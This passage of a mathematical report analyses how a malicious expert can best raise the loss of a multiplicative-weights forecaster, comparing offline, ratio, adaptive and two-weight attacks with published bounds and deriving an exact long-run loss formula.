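For ε = 1/e, the first two terms add up to less than 1.2. The last term does not involve ε, so the penalty factor affects only the part of the bound that doesn't grow with N.

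With μ = 0.9, N = 1,000 and ε = 1/e, the right-hand side is 10.9, so no offline attack can raise the learner's expected loss from 100 to more than 111. The learner's general guarantee only limits the loss to 159.

### The ratio policy

Etesami and colleagues also looked for an offline attack that beats always lying in games of ordinary length. They reasoned that a good attack should make the bonus term B large and still do the damage of a long run of lies. Their ratio policy uses the smallest whole numbers a and b with a/b = μ/(1 − μ). The malicious expert tells b lies, then a truths, and repeats this cycle for the first half of the game. In the second half it only lies.

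At μ = 0.5 the policy alternates single lies and truths. At μ = 0.8 each cycle has one lie and four truths, and at μ = 0.7 it has three lies and seven truths. During a cycle, the b lies raise x by bμ on average and the a truths lower it by a(1 − μ). These amounts are equal, so the average of x is back at zero when the cycle ends. The policy uses the smallest possible numbers because shorter blocks mean more switches between lies and truths, and every block of truths adds to B.

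The exact formula shows how much this achieves. With N = 10,000, μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e, the attacker tells 2,500 truths, in rounds 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 5,000. In a truthful round that follows t other rounds, each value of x near zero has a probability of about √(2/(πt)). This is also roughly the expected value of s(x − 1) − s(x), except in the early rounds, where it is smaller. The 2,500 expected values add up to 53.6, and multiplying by 1 − μ gives B = 26.8. The malicious expert has almost no weight left by the end of the game, so E F(x_N) is negligible.

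The ratio policy therefore has an excess loss of 0.96 + 26.8, or about 27.8. The learner's expected loss is about 5,028, compared with 5,001 if the malicious expert always lies and 5,000 with the honest expert alone.

The ratio policy requires a good estimate of μ, while always lying requires no knowledge of it. If μ is 0.8 but the attacker believes it is 0.5, the attacker alternates lies and truths, and x drifts upwards by 0.3 per round. The count soon leaves the useful range, and the truths add only about 0.2 to the excess loss however long the game lasts. With the correct cycle of one lie and four truths, the excess loss over 10,000 rounds would be more than 20.

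Etesami and colleagues ran simulations with ε = 1/e and several accuracies and starting weights. Always lying caused more loss than a second honest expert did in every case. The ratio policy caused more loss than always lying once the game was long enough, and its lead grew with the number of rounds.

They also computed the exact offline optimum for even horizons N from 10 to 26. At N = 26 there are about 67 million possible sequences of lies and truths. The ratio policy came very close to the optimum at every horizon tested and matched it at some, including N = 10, 14 and 16. They believe, but have not proved, that the optimal offline attack is always a kind of ratio policy with suitably rounded block lengths.

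### The exact optimum when the honest expert is right half the time

For μ = 0.5, the exact formula is enough to find the best offline attack. If the attacker's i-th truth comes in round r, the average of x just before it is (r − 1)/2 − (i − 1), which is 0 in round 2i − 1 and 1/2 in round 2i. The gain from a truth is largest at x = 0 and x = 1 and falls off symmetrically on both sides. The i-th truth therefore has the same expected gain in rounds 2i − 1 and 2i, and a smaller one in any other round, because x tends to be too low in earlier rounds and too high and more spread out in later ones.

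The attacker can put every truth in its best round by alternating lies and truths from the start. The wasted damage E F(x_N) depends only on the number of truths, because x_N is H minus that number. So for any given number of truths, the best offline attack is to alternate until the attacker has told them all, then lie in every remaining round. This confirms the paper's conjecture for μ = 0.5, though halfway through the game is usually not the best time to switch to lying every round.

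One more truth is worth telling when its gain exceeds the extra damage that it leaves unused at the end. With ε = 1/e, always lying is exactly optimal in games of up to 7 rounds, and telling one truth first becomes worthwhile at N = 8. The best number of truths is 2 for N = 10, 3 for N = 14 and 4 for N = 16. The ratio policy uses the same numbers, which agrees with the matches that Etesami and colleagues report. At N = 12 the ratio policy uses 3 truths when 2 would be best, but this reduces the expected loss by only 0.014.

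In longer games, the attacker should go on alternating well past the halfway point. The table gives excess losses for μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e:

| Rounds N | Honest baseline | Always lying | Ratio policy | Best offline attack | Upper bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.96 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.96 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 30.7 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 27.8 | 38.9 | 94.8 |

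The best attack alternates for about 80 rounds when N is 100, 930 rounds when N is 1,000, and 9,730 rounds when N is 10,000. It ends with only a short run of lies, long enough to use up most of the weight the malicious expert is likely to have by then.

In a long game, the largest excess loss an attacker can cause at μ = 0.5 is close to 0.4√N. The √N bound therefore has the right order, but its constant is more than twice as large as necessary. For other accuracies, an attacker that repeats the ratio policy's lie-and-truth cycle almost to the end causes an excess loss of about √(2μ(1 − μ)N/π). This is largest at μ = 0.5, where the honest expert's record is hardest to predict.

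### Two readings of Theorem 1

Etesami and colleagues conclude from their theorem that multiplicative weights is "not very robust against the malicious expert", because a naive attacker that always lies can do nearly as much harm as the most sophisticated one. They add that this conclusion holds only if the attacker knows the true outcome before it answers.

Bayraktar and colleagues interpret the same theorem differently. They point out that the learner's loss per round under the best offline attack tends to 1 − μ, the honest expert's error rate. They write that the malicious expert's extra power "cannot incur extra losses to the forecaster" (the learner).

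Both papers accept the same mathematics, but Bayraktar and colleagues are right about the size of the damage. The theorem concerns the ratio between the losses under the two attacks, and both losses include the (1 − μ)N that the honest expert would have caused anyway. The ratio would be close to 1 whether both attacks were devastating or nearly harmless. The always-lie formula shows that they are nearly harmless. In the 10,000-round example, the naive attack raises the learner's loss by 0.02% and the best offline attack by 0.8%.

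At N = 10,000, the best offline attack causes about 40 times as much excess loss as always lying, and this factor grows with √N. Theorem 1 doesn't show this difference because both excess losses are small compared with 5,000.

Etesami and colleagues show that a malicious expert with no information about the outcomes should choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin in every round. Such an expert is wrong half the time, which gives an expected excess loss of (μ − 1/2)ρ per round. Against this learner, with μ = 0.8 and ε = 1/e, the excess loss adds up to 1.22 over a long game, more than the 0.96 from an expert that knows every outcome and always lies. The coin-tosser does more damage because its correct predictions let it keep its influence for longer.

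An offline attacker causes no extra loss only in the sense that the extra loss per round approaches zero in the long run. The total excess loss from the best attack still grows without limit, and the extra loss per round can take many rounds to become small. With ε = 0.99, μ = 0.5 and only 1,000 rounds, always lying raises the learner's expected loss from 500 to about 569, an increase of 14%.

The measured damage also depends on what replaces the malicious expert. The excess loss compares the malicious expert with a second honest expert of accuracy μ. If the malicious expert always told the truth, the learner's total loss would stay below 0.96 for ε = 1/e. Compared with that, always lying adds about 5,000 units to the learner's loss over 10,000 rounds at μ = 0.5. Nearly all of this increase comes from losing the expert's correct predictions, which the learner would also lose if the malicious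 expert left the game.

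## 2020: computing the best adaptive attack

An online attacker can see its own weight, so it can time its lies and truths much better than an offline attacker, which does limited damage because it lacks this information. Truong had computed the best online policy for an 18-round game with absolute loss. Etesami and colleagues showed that the same kind of calculation is feasible for games of any practical length.

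### The recursion

The method is again dynamic programming on the net penalty count x, where V_n(x) is the largest expected loss the attacker can still cause with n rounds left. The value of each choice is the expected loss in the current round plus the average of V_(n−1) over the two possible next counts, which are x + 1 and x after a lie, or x and x − 1 after a truth.

Etesami and colleagues number the rounds from the start of the game and use the relative weight ρ instead of x. Bayraktar and colleagues count the remaining rounds, as this report does. The recursion is the same in both papers.

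### The last two rounds

In this example, μ = 0.5, ε = 1/e and the weights start equal, so x starts at 0. In the last round the attacker always lies, because a lie causes ρ more loss than a truth and there are no later rounds to affect. The value is V_1(x) = 0.5 + 0.5s(x), which is 0.866 at x = −1, 0.75 at x = 0 and 0.634 at x = 1.

With two rounds left, a lie costs the learner 0.75 now. Half the time the honest expert contradicts it and the last round is worth 0.634. Otherwise the weights don't change and the last round is worth 0.75. The total is

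0.75 + 0.5 × 0.634 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.442.

A truth costs the learner only 0.25 now. The last round is then worth 0.75 if the honest expert was right and 0.866 if it erred, for a total of

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.866 = 1.058.

Lying in the first round is better by 0.384, because an attacker who tells the truth gives up 0.5 in that round and gets back only 0.116 in the second.

### When a truth starts to pay

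Comparing the two choices gives a simple rule for every round. If the honest expert is right, a truth leaves the count at x, where a lie would have raised it to x + 1. If the honest expert errs, a truth lowers the count to x − 1, where a lie would have left it at x. Either way, the count ends up exactly one lower than it would have been after a lie. The attacker pays ρ in the current round for this one unit, and telling the truth is better when

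μ[V_(n−1)(x) − V_(n−1)(x + 1)] + (1 − μ)[V_(n−1)(x − 1) − V_(n−1)(x)] > s(x).

The left side is the unit's value over the remaining n − 1 rounds. It is zero in the last round because the attacker has no later lie in which to use the extra weight. When more rounds remain, the attacker can use that weight more than once.

If the honest expert has contradicted two lies, then x = 2 and ρ = 0.119. With μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e, a unit is worth 0.055 if one round follows, 0.096 if two follow and 0.125 if three follow. Only the last value exceeds ρ, so at x = 2 telling the truth is better than lying when at least four rounds are left, counting the current one.

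The table continues the calculation. Each entry gives the better choice and the excess loss the attacker can still cause, which is V_n(x) minus 0.5 for each remaining round.

| Rounds left | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lie, 0.250 | lie, 0.134 | lie, 0.060 |
| 2 | lie, 0.442 | lie, 0.232 | lie, 0.101 |
| 3 | lie, 0.587 | lie, 0.301 | lie, 0.130 |
| 4 | lie, 0.694 | lie, 0.350 | truth, 0.156 |
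| 5 | lie, 0.772 | truth, 0.387 | truth, 0.193 |
| 6 | lie, 0.830 | truth, 0.445 | truth, 0.231 |

At x = 1 with five rounds left, telling the truth is better than lying by only 0.00001. With more rounds left, the choices in these three columns are the same as in the bottom row.

When the game starts with equal weights, the best online attack follows a simple rule. The malicious expert lies while the weights are equal. After a lie that the honest expert contradicts, it tells the truth until the honest expert errs, which makes the weights equal again, and then it resumes lying. In the last four rounds it lies regardless of the weights. The same rule is optimal when the honest expert's accuracy is 0.9, but the malicious expert then tells the truth for far more of the game because it waits longer for each error.

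How many rounds must remain for telling the truth to be worthwhile depends on the penalty. With ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, one lie contradicted by the honest expert cuts the malicious expert's relative weight from 0.5 to 0.091, and telling the truth once can restore it to 0.5. After such a lie, telling the truth is the better choice with just two rounds left. In a three-round game, the attacker should lie first, tell the truth next if the honest expert contradicted the lie, and lie in the last round.

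Etesami and colleagues don't give a closed formula for the best policy. They write that solving the recursion by hand "seems to be a tedious task", because the functions that update ρ are nonlinear. Under the policy just described, the malicious expert tells the truth below some threshold of relative weight and lies above it. Etesami and colleagues leave open whether the best online policy always has such a threshold.

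### Why the calculation stays small

The number of possible online attacks grows from 128 for three rounds to 2^1023, a 308-digit number, for ten. A tree of all possible outcomes is smaller but still grows exponentially. Each round has four possible results, because each expert can be right or wrong, so ten rounds give about a million paths.

The weights depend only on x, so most of these paths lead to weights that other paths also reach. After k rounds, x must be a whole number from −k to k, so it has 2k + 1 possible values. After ten rounds, it has 21. The attacker needs to know only the current value of x and how many rounds are left.

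(Etesami and colleagues give the number of weights at level k of their tree as 2k − 1, which is correct if the starting point is level 1. The weights they list for that level number 2k + 1, as they would if the starting point were level 0. The difference doesn't affect the growth rate.)

At the start of round k there are 2k − 1 possible counts, so N rounds have 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2N − 1) = N² combinations of round and count. A program fills in one table entry for each combination, starting with the last round. During the game, the attacker only looks up the entry for the current round and count.

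*Adversarial Policies in Learning Systems with Malicious Experts* (Etesami, Kiyavash and Poor, 2020), the first version of the paper, gave a running time of O(N²), meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to N². The published version gives O(N³), but the original bound is tighter. To fill in one entry, the program reads three values from the next round's row, does a few multiplications and additions, and compares two numbers. This takes the same amount of work however long the game is, so N² entries need O(N²) steps.

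The published proof multiplies the N² states by the N rounds to get N³. N² already counts the states across all rounds, so multiplying by N counts the rounds twice. O(N³) is still a correct upper bound, but for a game of 1,000 rounds it gives about a billion steps when about a million are enough. An ordinary computer can do a million steps almost instantly.

### How much the adaptive attack gains

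In Etesami and colleagues' simulations, the optimal online policy caused more loss than either always lying or the ratio policy, and both gaps grew with the number of rounds.

They also report that the online attack caused strictly more loss than the best offline attack. With μ = 0.5 and equal starting weights, this is true only in games of six or more rounds. In shorter games, the best online and offline attackers both lie every time. At N = 6, the online attacker's advantage is about 0.001.

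The recursion gives the size of the gap in longer games. These are the excess losses for μ = 0.5, ε = 1/e and equal starting weights:

| Rounds N | Always lying | Ratio policy | Best offline attack | Best online attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 58.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 27.8 | 38.9 | 578 |

When the number of rounds increases tenfold, the damage from the best offline attack grows by a factor of a little over three, and the damage from the best online attack by a factor of almost ten. Over 10,000 rounds, the best online attack raises the learner's expected loss from 5,000 to 5,578, or nearly 12%, while the best offline attack raises it by 0.8%.

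The online attack does much better because it tells nearly all its truths at x = 1, while the offline attacker cannot keep x at that value. By the exact formula for the excess loss, a truth told at x = 1 adds 0.116 to the loss on average. The online attacker tells such truths in about half of the rounds, so it adds about 0.058 per round for as long as the game lasts.

An accurate honest expert limits the damage, but online attacks can still do more than offline ones. At μ = 0.9 and N = 1,000, a learner that followed only the honest expert would have a loss of 100. The best online attack raises the loss to 121.6, whereas no offline attack can raise it above 111.

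### An attacker that doesn't know the outcomes

All these figures are for a malicious expert that knows the true outcome before it answers, whereas the coin-tossing attacker knows nothing about the outcomes, which may follow any sequence.

To prove that fair coin tosses are the attacker's best policy, Etesami and colleagues look at a single round. Suppose the attacker answers 0 with probability q. The learner's expected loss is then 1 − μ + μρ − qρ if the outcome is 0, and 1 − μ + μρ − (1 − q)ρ if the outcome is 1. The attacker doesn't know the outcome, so it chooses q to maximize the smaller of the two losses. The losses are equal at q = 1/2, and any other q lowers one of them.

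This argument leaves out how the answer affects later weights, but its result is correct. If fair coin tosses decided the outcomes, an uninformed attacker would be wrong with probability one half in every round, whatever had happened before, so every policy would cause the same expected loss. An attacker that tosses its own coin causes that expected loss on every sequence of outcomes. Any other policy has the same average over all sequences, so it does no better on at least one of them. Random answers therefore give the attacker the highest expected loss that it can guarantee.

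That guaranteed loss is small. Against an honest expert of accuracy 0.5, the uninformed attacker does no damage, because both experts are right equally often, whereas the informed online attacker causes an excess loss of 578 in the same 10,000-round game. At μ = 0.8, the uninformed attacker causes an excess loss of about 1.2, and an informed one that follows the rule described above causes about 370. If the honest expert is right less than half the time, random answers reduce the learner's loss. Nearly all the damage an adaptive attacker can do therefore depends on its knowing the truth.

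An attacker may also know only some of the outcomes. Etesami and colleagues describe a "conservative" adversary that attacks when it knows the outcome and otherwise copies the honest expert to protect its credibility. Copying leaves the relative weights unchanged and adds nothing to the excess loss. If the attacker's knowledge is unrelated to the honest expert's errors, the excess loss is the same as in a shorter game containing only the rounds whose outcomes it knows. At μ = 0.5, an attacker that knows 1,000 of 10,000 outcomes could cause an excess loss of about 58, a tenth of what it could cause if it knew them all. To copy the honest expert, however, the attacker would have to see that expert's answer before giving its own, which the model otherwise rules out.

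## March 2020: the long-run damage of an adaptive attack

The recursion gives the best online attack for one combination of horizon, accuracy and penalty factor at a time. At μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e, the excess loss grew almost linearly, by about 0.058 per round. In March 2020, Bayraktar and colleagues looked for a formula that covers all accuracies. They studied the largest expected loss per round, V_N/N, as the horizon N grows.

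For offline attacks, this loss per round tends to 1 − μ, the honest expert's error rate. Bayraktar and colleagues proved that online attacks keep it above 1 − μ forever, but cannot push it past 1 − μ² in the long run. They proved the lower bound with a very simple attack and the upper bound with a differential equation.

### An attack that uses only two weights

Suppose the malicious expert starts with relative weight ρ, and let g(ρ) be its relative weight after the honest expert contradicts one lie. The malicious expert lies whenever its relative weight is ρ and tells the truth whenever it is g(ρ).

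The weight is always either ρ or g(ρ), because a contradicted lie moves it from ρ to g(ρ) and a contradicted truth moves it back to ρ. With equal starting weights and ε = 1/e, these values are 0.5 and 0.269. The recursion produced this same rule for μ = 0.5 and μ = 0.9, except for the lies in the last few rounds.

The weight follows a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one:

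| Current weight | Answer | Chance that the next weight is ρ | Chance that the next weight is g(ρ) | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | lie | 1 − μ | μ | 1 − μ + μρ |
| g(ρ) | truth | 1 − μ | μ | (1 − μ)(1 − g(ρ)) |

Both rows have the same probabilities because, whatever the current weight, the next one is ρ if the honest expert errs in this round and g(ρ) if it is right. From the second round on, the malicious expert has weight ρ with probability 1 − μ and weight g(ρ) with probability μ. These probabilities stay the same from one round to the next, so they are the chain's stationary distribution. Bayraktar and colleagues use a general convergence theorem to find the long-run average, but this chain reaches its stationary distribution after a single round.

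Weighting the two expected losses by these shares gives

(1 − μ)(1 − μ + μρ) + μ(1 − μ)(1 − g(ρ)) = 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g(ρ)).

Since g(ρ) is smaller than ρ, the result is always above 1 − μ. At μ = 0.5, the learner loses 0.75 on average when the malicious expert lies with weight 0.5, and 0.366 when it tells the truth with weight 0.269, for an average of 0.558.

We can also get the extra term by following the weight from ρ down to g(ρ) and back. In one round on the way down, the malicious expert lies and the honest expert is right, so the learner loses ρ. In one round on the way back, the malicious expert tells the truth and the honest expert errs, so the learner loses 1 − g(ρ). A learner that followed only the honest expert would lose 0 in the first of these rounds and 1 in the second. In the remaining rounds the two experts agree, so both learners lose the same amount. Each cycle therefore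 adds ρ − g(ρ) to the loss. The way down takes 1/μ rounds on average and the way back takes 1/(1 − μ), so a full cycle averages 1/(μ(1 − μ)) rounds, which is 4 at μ = 0.5 and about 11 at μ = 0.9.

Under this rule, the attacker lies in the first round. After that, it tells the truth if the honest expert was right in the previous round and lies if the honest expert was wrong. The attacker doesn't have to calculate any weights or know μ or ε, whereas the offline ratio policy depends on a good estimate of μ.

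The malicious expert's errors are thus a copy of the honest expert's, delayed by one round. From the second round on, it is right with probability μ, independently of whether the honest expert is right in the same round. Its record alone looks like that of a second honest expert with the same accuracy, but with two honest experts the learner's average loss would be exactly 1 − μ per round. The extra loss comes entirely from timing, because the malicious expert errs only at the higher of its two weights, whereas a second honest expert would be equally likely to err at any weight.

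### From the recursion to a differential equation

An upper bound has to cover every possible online attack. To find such a bound, Bayraktar and colleagues divided the number of rounds remaining, the net penalty count and the loss by N, the total number of rounds. If n rounds remain and the count is x, the scaled quantities are t = n/N, y = x/N and U(t, y) = V_n(x)/N. Each round changes t by 1/N and changes y by 1/N or not at all. When N is large, these steps are so small that we can treat t and y as continuous.

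If the attacker lies, the recursion gives

V_n(x) − V_(n−1)(x) = 1 − μ + μs(x) + μ[V_(n−1)(x + 1) − V_(n−1)(x)].

The left side is the value of having one more round, which turns into ∂U/∂t, the rate at which U changes with t. The bracket on the right turns into ∂U/∂y. The same steps work for a truth, and since the attacker takes the better choice, the limit is the partial differential equation

∂U/∂t = max{1 − μ + μS(y) + μ ∂U/∂y, (1 − μ)(1 − S(y)) − (1 − μ) ∂U/∂y},

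with U(0, y) = 0, because no loss is possible when no rounds remain. (Bayraktar and colleagues work with −V, so some signs in their version are reversed.)

The step function S replaces s. It equals 1 for negative y and 0 for positive y. In a game of 10,000 rounds, y = 0.001 corresponds to x = 10, where the malicious expert's relative weight is already below 0.0001 for ε = 1/e. On this scale, the range in which both experts have noticeable weight shrinks to the point y = 0. The penalty factor ε also drops out, so the equation is the same however heavily the learner penalizes mistakes.

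The effect of the honest expert's luck also disappears, because random variation in x is of order √N and becomes negligible after division by N. Only the average movements remain. *Prediction against a limited adversary* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang, 2020) uses the same method for a different game, in which the learner also chooses its best move in every round. The paper divides by the square root of the number of rounds instead, and the randomness of single rounds produces second derivatives in its limiting equation.

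The solution for the malicious expert's problem has three parts:

- U = t if y ≤ −μt
- U = (1 − μ²)t − μy if −μt ≤ y ≤ (1 − μ)t
- U = (1 − μ)t if y ≥ (1 − μ)t

In a game of 1,000 rounds with μ = 0.8, if x starts at −800 or lower, the malicious expert can lie in every round and still keep most of the weight until almost the end, so the learner loses about 1 per round. If x starts at 200 or higher, the malicious expert could not get back to equal weights before the end even by telling the truth in every round, and the learner loses 200, the same as with the honest expert alone.

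Between these two points, the malicious expert's best plan in the rescaled game is to move to equal weights and stay there. From x = 100, it gets there by telling the truth for 500 rounds, during which the learner loses 100. The learner then loses 0.36 per round over the remaining 500 rounds, or 180, for a total of 280. If the experts start with equal weights, the total is 360.

### What a viscosity solution is for

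The slope of this solution changes suddenly along the lines y = −μt and y = (1 − μ)t, so the derivatives in the equation don't exist there. The function S also jumps at y = 0. Requiring the equation to hold only where the derivatives exist would usually admit many different solutions.

Viscosity solutions are a way to select the right solution. At a kink, we take a smooth function that touches U from above or below and put its derivatives into the equation in place of U's. The equation then becomes an inequality, whose direction depends on whether the function touches U from above or below. A viscosity solution satisfies the inequality for every such function. At y = 0, the inequality only has to hold for one of the two values of S.

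Bayraktar and colleagues prove that their equation has exactly one viscosity solution, using results by Barles, Briani and Chasseigne on control problems with different rules on the two sides of a boundary.

A function that satisfies only the inequalities for one side is called a subsolution or a supersolution, depending on the side. Either is enough for a bound. Bayraktar and colleagues show that, in the limit of long games, the rescaled losses satisfy the inequalities on one side, and that no function that satisfies them can be larger than U. At equal starting weights, the long-run loss per round is therefore at most U(1, 0) = 1 − μ². *New Potential-Based Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* similarly uses subsolutions and supersolutions of suitable equations to look for better bounds on regret.

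Proving that the rescaled losses converge to U would also require the inequalities for the other side. The exact calculation below shows that, for a fixed penalty factor, the rescaled losses don't converge to U at equal weights.

### The strategy behind 1 − μ²

Bayraktar and colleagues also describe U as the value of a control problem in which the attacker steers y continuously. At y = 0 the attacker can hold y in place by mixing lies and truths. A lie raises x by μ on average and a truth lowers it by 1 − μ, so the movements cancel if the attacker lies in a share 1 − μ of the rounds and tells the truth in the rest.

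The attacker can also choose whether to give each answer when the malicious expert's weight is just below or just above the honest expert's. Just below, the malicious expert's relative weight in the rescaled game is 0, so the learner follows the honest expert and loses 1 − μ on average, whether or not the malicious expert lies. Just above, the malicious expert's relative weight is 1, so the learner loses 1 if the malicious expert lies and nothing if it tells the truth.

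It is therefore best to tell every truth just below equal weights and every lie just above. The truths take up a share μ of the time and cost 1 − μ each, while the lies take up the rest and cost 1 each. The average loss is

μ(1 − μ) + (1 − μ) · 1 = 1 − μ².

The two-weight attack has the same shares of lies and truths. Putting ρ = 1 and g(ρ) = 0 into its formula gives 1 − μ². The two published bounds therefore differ only in how far one contradicted lie lowers the malicious expert's weight. In the original game, one such lie can't take the expert from all the weight to none. The proof of the upper bound allows this drop at y = 0, where the expert has weight 1 when it lies and weight 0 when it tells the truth.

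An attacker that moves between very high and very low weights, by telling several lies and then several truths, does less damage in the same time than one that repeats a short cycle. With ε = 1/e, suppose it lies until x has risen from −3 to 3, then tells the truth until x is back at −3. The truths cancel most of the excess loss that the lies add, so the whole loop adds only s(−3) − s(3) = 0.905. A cycle between x = 0 and x = 1 adds 0.231 and takes a sixth as long, so six of these cycles would add 1.386 in the same time.

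### The exact long-run loss

The published bounds are far apart, at 0.558 and 0.75 for μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e. The January 2021 journal version of the paper by Bayraktar and colleagues still gives an upper and a lower bound rather than an exact value, and the published version of the paper by Etesami and colleagues cites these bounds without narrowing them. No later paper appears to state the exact value. The calculation below finds that value for any fixed ε and equal starting weights, and is not taken from the literature.

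It starts from the exact formula for the excess loss of any attack:

excess loss = F(0) − E F(x_N) + (1 − μ) E Σ [s(x − 1) − s(x)],

where F(x) = s(x) + s(x + 1) + … is the damage still available at count x, and the last sum runs over the truthful rounds.

Among whole numbers x, the difference s(x − 1) − s(x) is largest at 0 and 1, where it equals

D = 1/2 − ε/(1 + ε) = (1 − ε) / (2(1 + ε)).

For ε = 1/e, D is 0.231. If the attacker tells T truths on average, the last term of the formula is at most (1 − μ)DT.

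The attacker can't profit from an unlimited number of truths, because each one adds to the damage it must still do before the end. Since x_N is the honest expert's number of correct answers minus the number of truths, its average is μN − T. Also, F(x) is at least −x. This holds for positive x because F is positive. For x = −3, F(−3) = s(−3) + s(−2) + s(−1) + F(0). The first three terms add up to 3 − (s(1) + s(2) + s(3)), and F(0) is larger than s(1) + s(2) + s(3), so F(−3) is greater than 3. The same argument works for every negative whole number.

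The expected unused damage E F(x_N) is therefore at least T − μN, and it is never negative. Up to T = μN, each truth can add at most (1 − μ)D to the excess loss. Beyond that point, each further truth raises the minimum amount of unused damage by 1, while its gain is still at most (1 − μ)D, which is below 1/2. The upper bound is thus highest at T = μN, and every online attack satisfies

excess loss ≤ F(0) + μ(1 − μ)DN.

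The two-weight attack nearly reaches this bound. With equal starting weights, the opening lie adds μ/2 to the excess loss, and each later round adds μ(1 − μ)D. Its total is μ/2 + μ(1 − μ)D(N − 1). When we divide both expressions by N, the constants disappear in the long run and the two limits agree. The largest long-run loss per round is therefore

1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(1 − ε) / (2(1 + ε)).

The recursion provides an independent check. These are excess losses for μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e:

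| Rounds N | Two-weight attack | Best online attack, from the recursion | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| 10,000 | 577.8 | 578.1 | 578.6 |

The best attack does slightly more damage than the two-weight attack because the malicious expert lies in the last few rounds, when it no longer needs to preserve its weight. The two outer columns differ by less than F(0), which is 0.96 for this penalty, however long the game lasts.

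This argument also gives the upper bound of 1 − μ² without a differential equation. The difference s(x − 1) − s(x) never exceeds 1, so we can replace D by 1, which gives a long-run loss of at most 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ) = 1 − μ².

### How large the damage is

The next table compares the exact value with the published bound and with the learner's general guarantee, all for ε = 1/e and equal starting weights. The last column shows the guarantee for a long game, which is 1.58 times the honest expert's error rate.

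| Honest expert's accuracy μ | Best offline attack | Best online attack, exact value | Published upper bound 1 − μ² | General guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.558 | 0.750 | 0.791 |
| 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.349 | 0.510 | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.237 | 0.360 | 0.316 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.190 | 0.158 |

The extra loss per round is largest at μ = 0.5. But as a share of the loss the honest expert would cause alone, the extra loss is μD, which rises with accuracy from 12% at μ = 0.5 to 21% at μ = 0.9. With equal starting weights, D is always below 1/2, so no online attack can raise the learner's long-run loss by as much as half, even with a very harsh penalty.

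Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights "cannot resist the corruption" of a malicious expert, and they are right that a learner with a fixed penalty factor never averages out the damage. But their upper bound greatly overstates the possible damage. At μ = 0.5, it allows a 50% increase in loss, more than four times the true figure.

For accurate honest experts, the guarantee that Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1992 is stronger than the new upper bound of 1 − μ². With ε = 1/e, this is true whenever μ is above 0.58. The new bound is stronger for less accurate experts, and at every accuracy if the penalty is so harsh that ε is below about 0.2.

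### When the loss approaches 1 − μ²

With equal starting weights, as the penalty approaches its harshest (ε → 0), D approaches 1/2 and the long-run loss approaches 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)/2. At μ = 0.5, this limit is 0.625, halfway between the offline value and the published bound.

The starting weights matter because they limit which relative weights the malicious expert can reach. If the experts start equal, the net penalty count is a whole number and the two-weight attack must use 0.5 as one of its weights. A contradicted lie can then lower the malicious expert's weight by at most 0.5. The drop can be larger if the two weights are on opposite sides of 0.5 and equally far from it.

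The malicious expert gets this best pair if it starts with relative weight 1/(1 + √ε), which corresponds to x = −1/2. After one contradicted lie, its relative weight is √ε/(1 + √ε), so the drop is (1 − √ε)/(1 + √ε). With ε = 0.01, the malicious expert starts with ten times the honest expert's weight, and one contradicted lie leaves it with a tenth of the honest expert's weight. If the honest expert then errs once while the malicious expert tells the truth, the original ratio is restored. The argument for the exact value applies with this drop in place of D.

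For μ = 0.5, the long-run losses are:

| Penalty factor ε | Equal starting weights | Best starting weight for the attacker | Loss from that starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/e | 0.558 | 0.622 | 0.561 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 0.760 | 0.630 |
| 0.01 | 0.623 | 0.909 | 0.705 |
| 0.0001 | 0.625 | 0.990 | 0.745 |

As ε approaches 0, the best starting weight approaches 1, the drop approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0.75. The published upper bound is therefore the lowest that holds for all penalty factors and starting weights, but no single penalty factor attains it. With ε = 1/e, using the best starting weight instead of an equal one adds only 0.003 to the loss per round.

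Starting with other unequal weights makes no difference in the long run if x is a whole number. For example, a malicious expert that starts at x = 3 has a relative weight of 0.047. At μ = 0.5 and ε = 1/e, the published lower bound for this start is only 0.507, because it is derived for an attacker that keeps moving between x = 3 and x = 4. The attacker can instead tell the truth until the honest expert has erred twice, which takes four rounds on average and brings x down to 1. It can then follow the usual two-weight attack, so the long-run loss per round is again 0.558.

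### Why a fixed sequence cannot do the same

In the two-weight attack, the attacker tells the truth once for each time the honest expert was right, one round later, which keeps the net penalty count at 0 or 1. The attacker only has to know the current outcome and whether the honest expert was right in the last round.

An offline attacker can't time its true predictions in this way, so its count x drifts. If it alternates lies and truths for 10,000 rounds at μ = 0.5, the chance that x is 0 or 1 near the end is about 1.6%. When the honest expert errs in a late round in which the attacker tells the truth, the attacker therefore regains about 0.008 of relative weight on average, compared with 0.231 in the online attack. As a result, the loss per round returns to 1 − μ in the offline attack but stays above it in the online attack.

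### The threshold policy again

The two-weight attack is also a threshold policy like those Truong studied for attackers who discount later losses. With equal starting weights and ε = 1/e, any threshold between 0.269 and 0.5 makes the attacker lie when its weight is 0.5 and tell the truth when its weight is 0.269. For a discount factor of β = 0.99, the thresholds at accuracies of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all fall in this range, so the best discounted attack is the two-weight attack.

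A less patient attacker lets its weight fall further. In the earlier example with β = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, the weight ends up moving between 0.269 and 0.119, and each cycle adds 0.150 to the loss before discounting, instead of 0.231. But the attacker does more damage at the start, when losses count most.

Without discounting, a lie followed by a truth does more damage than a truth followed by a lie if the current weight ρ is above the average of the weights one step higher and one step lower, which happens exactly when ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.5 the two orders do equal damage, so the attacker can alternate between weights of 0.5 and 0.269 or between 0.731 and 0.5 and cause the same loss per round in the long run.

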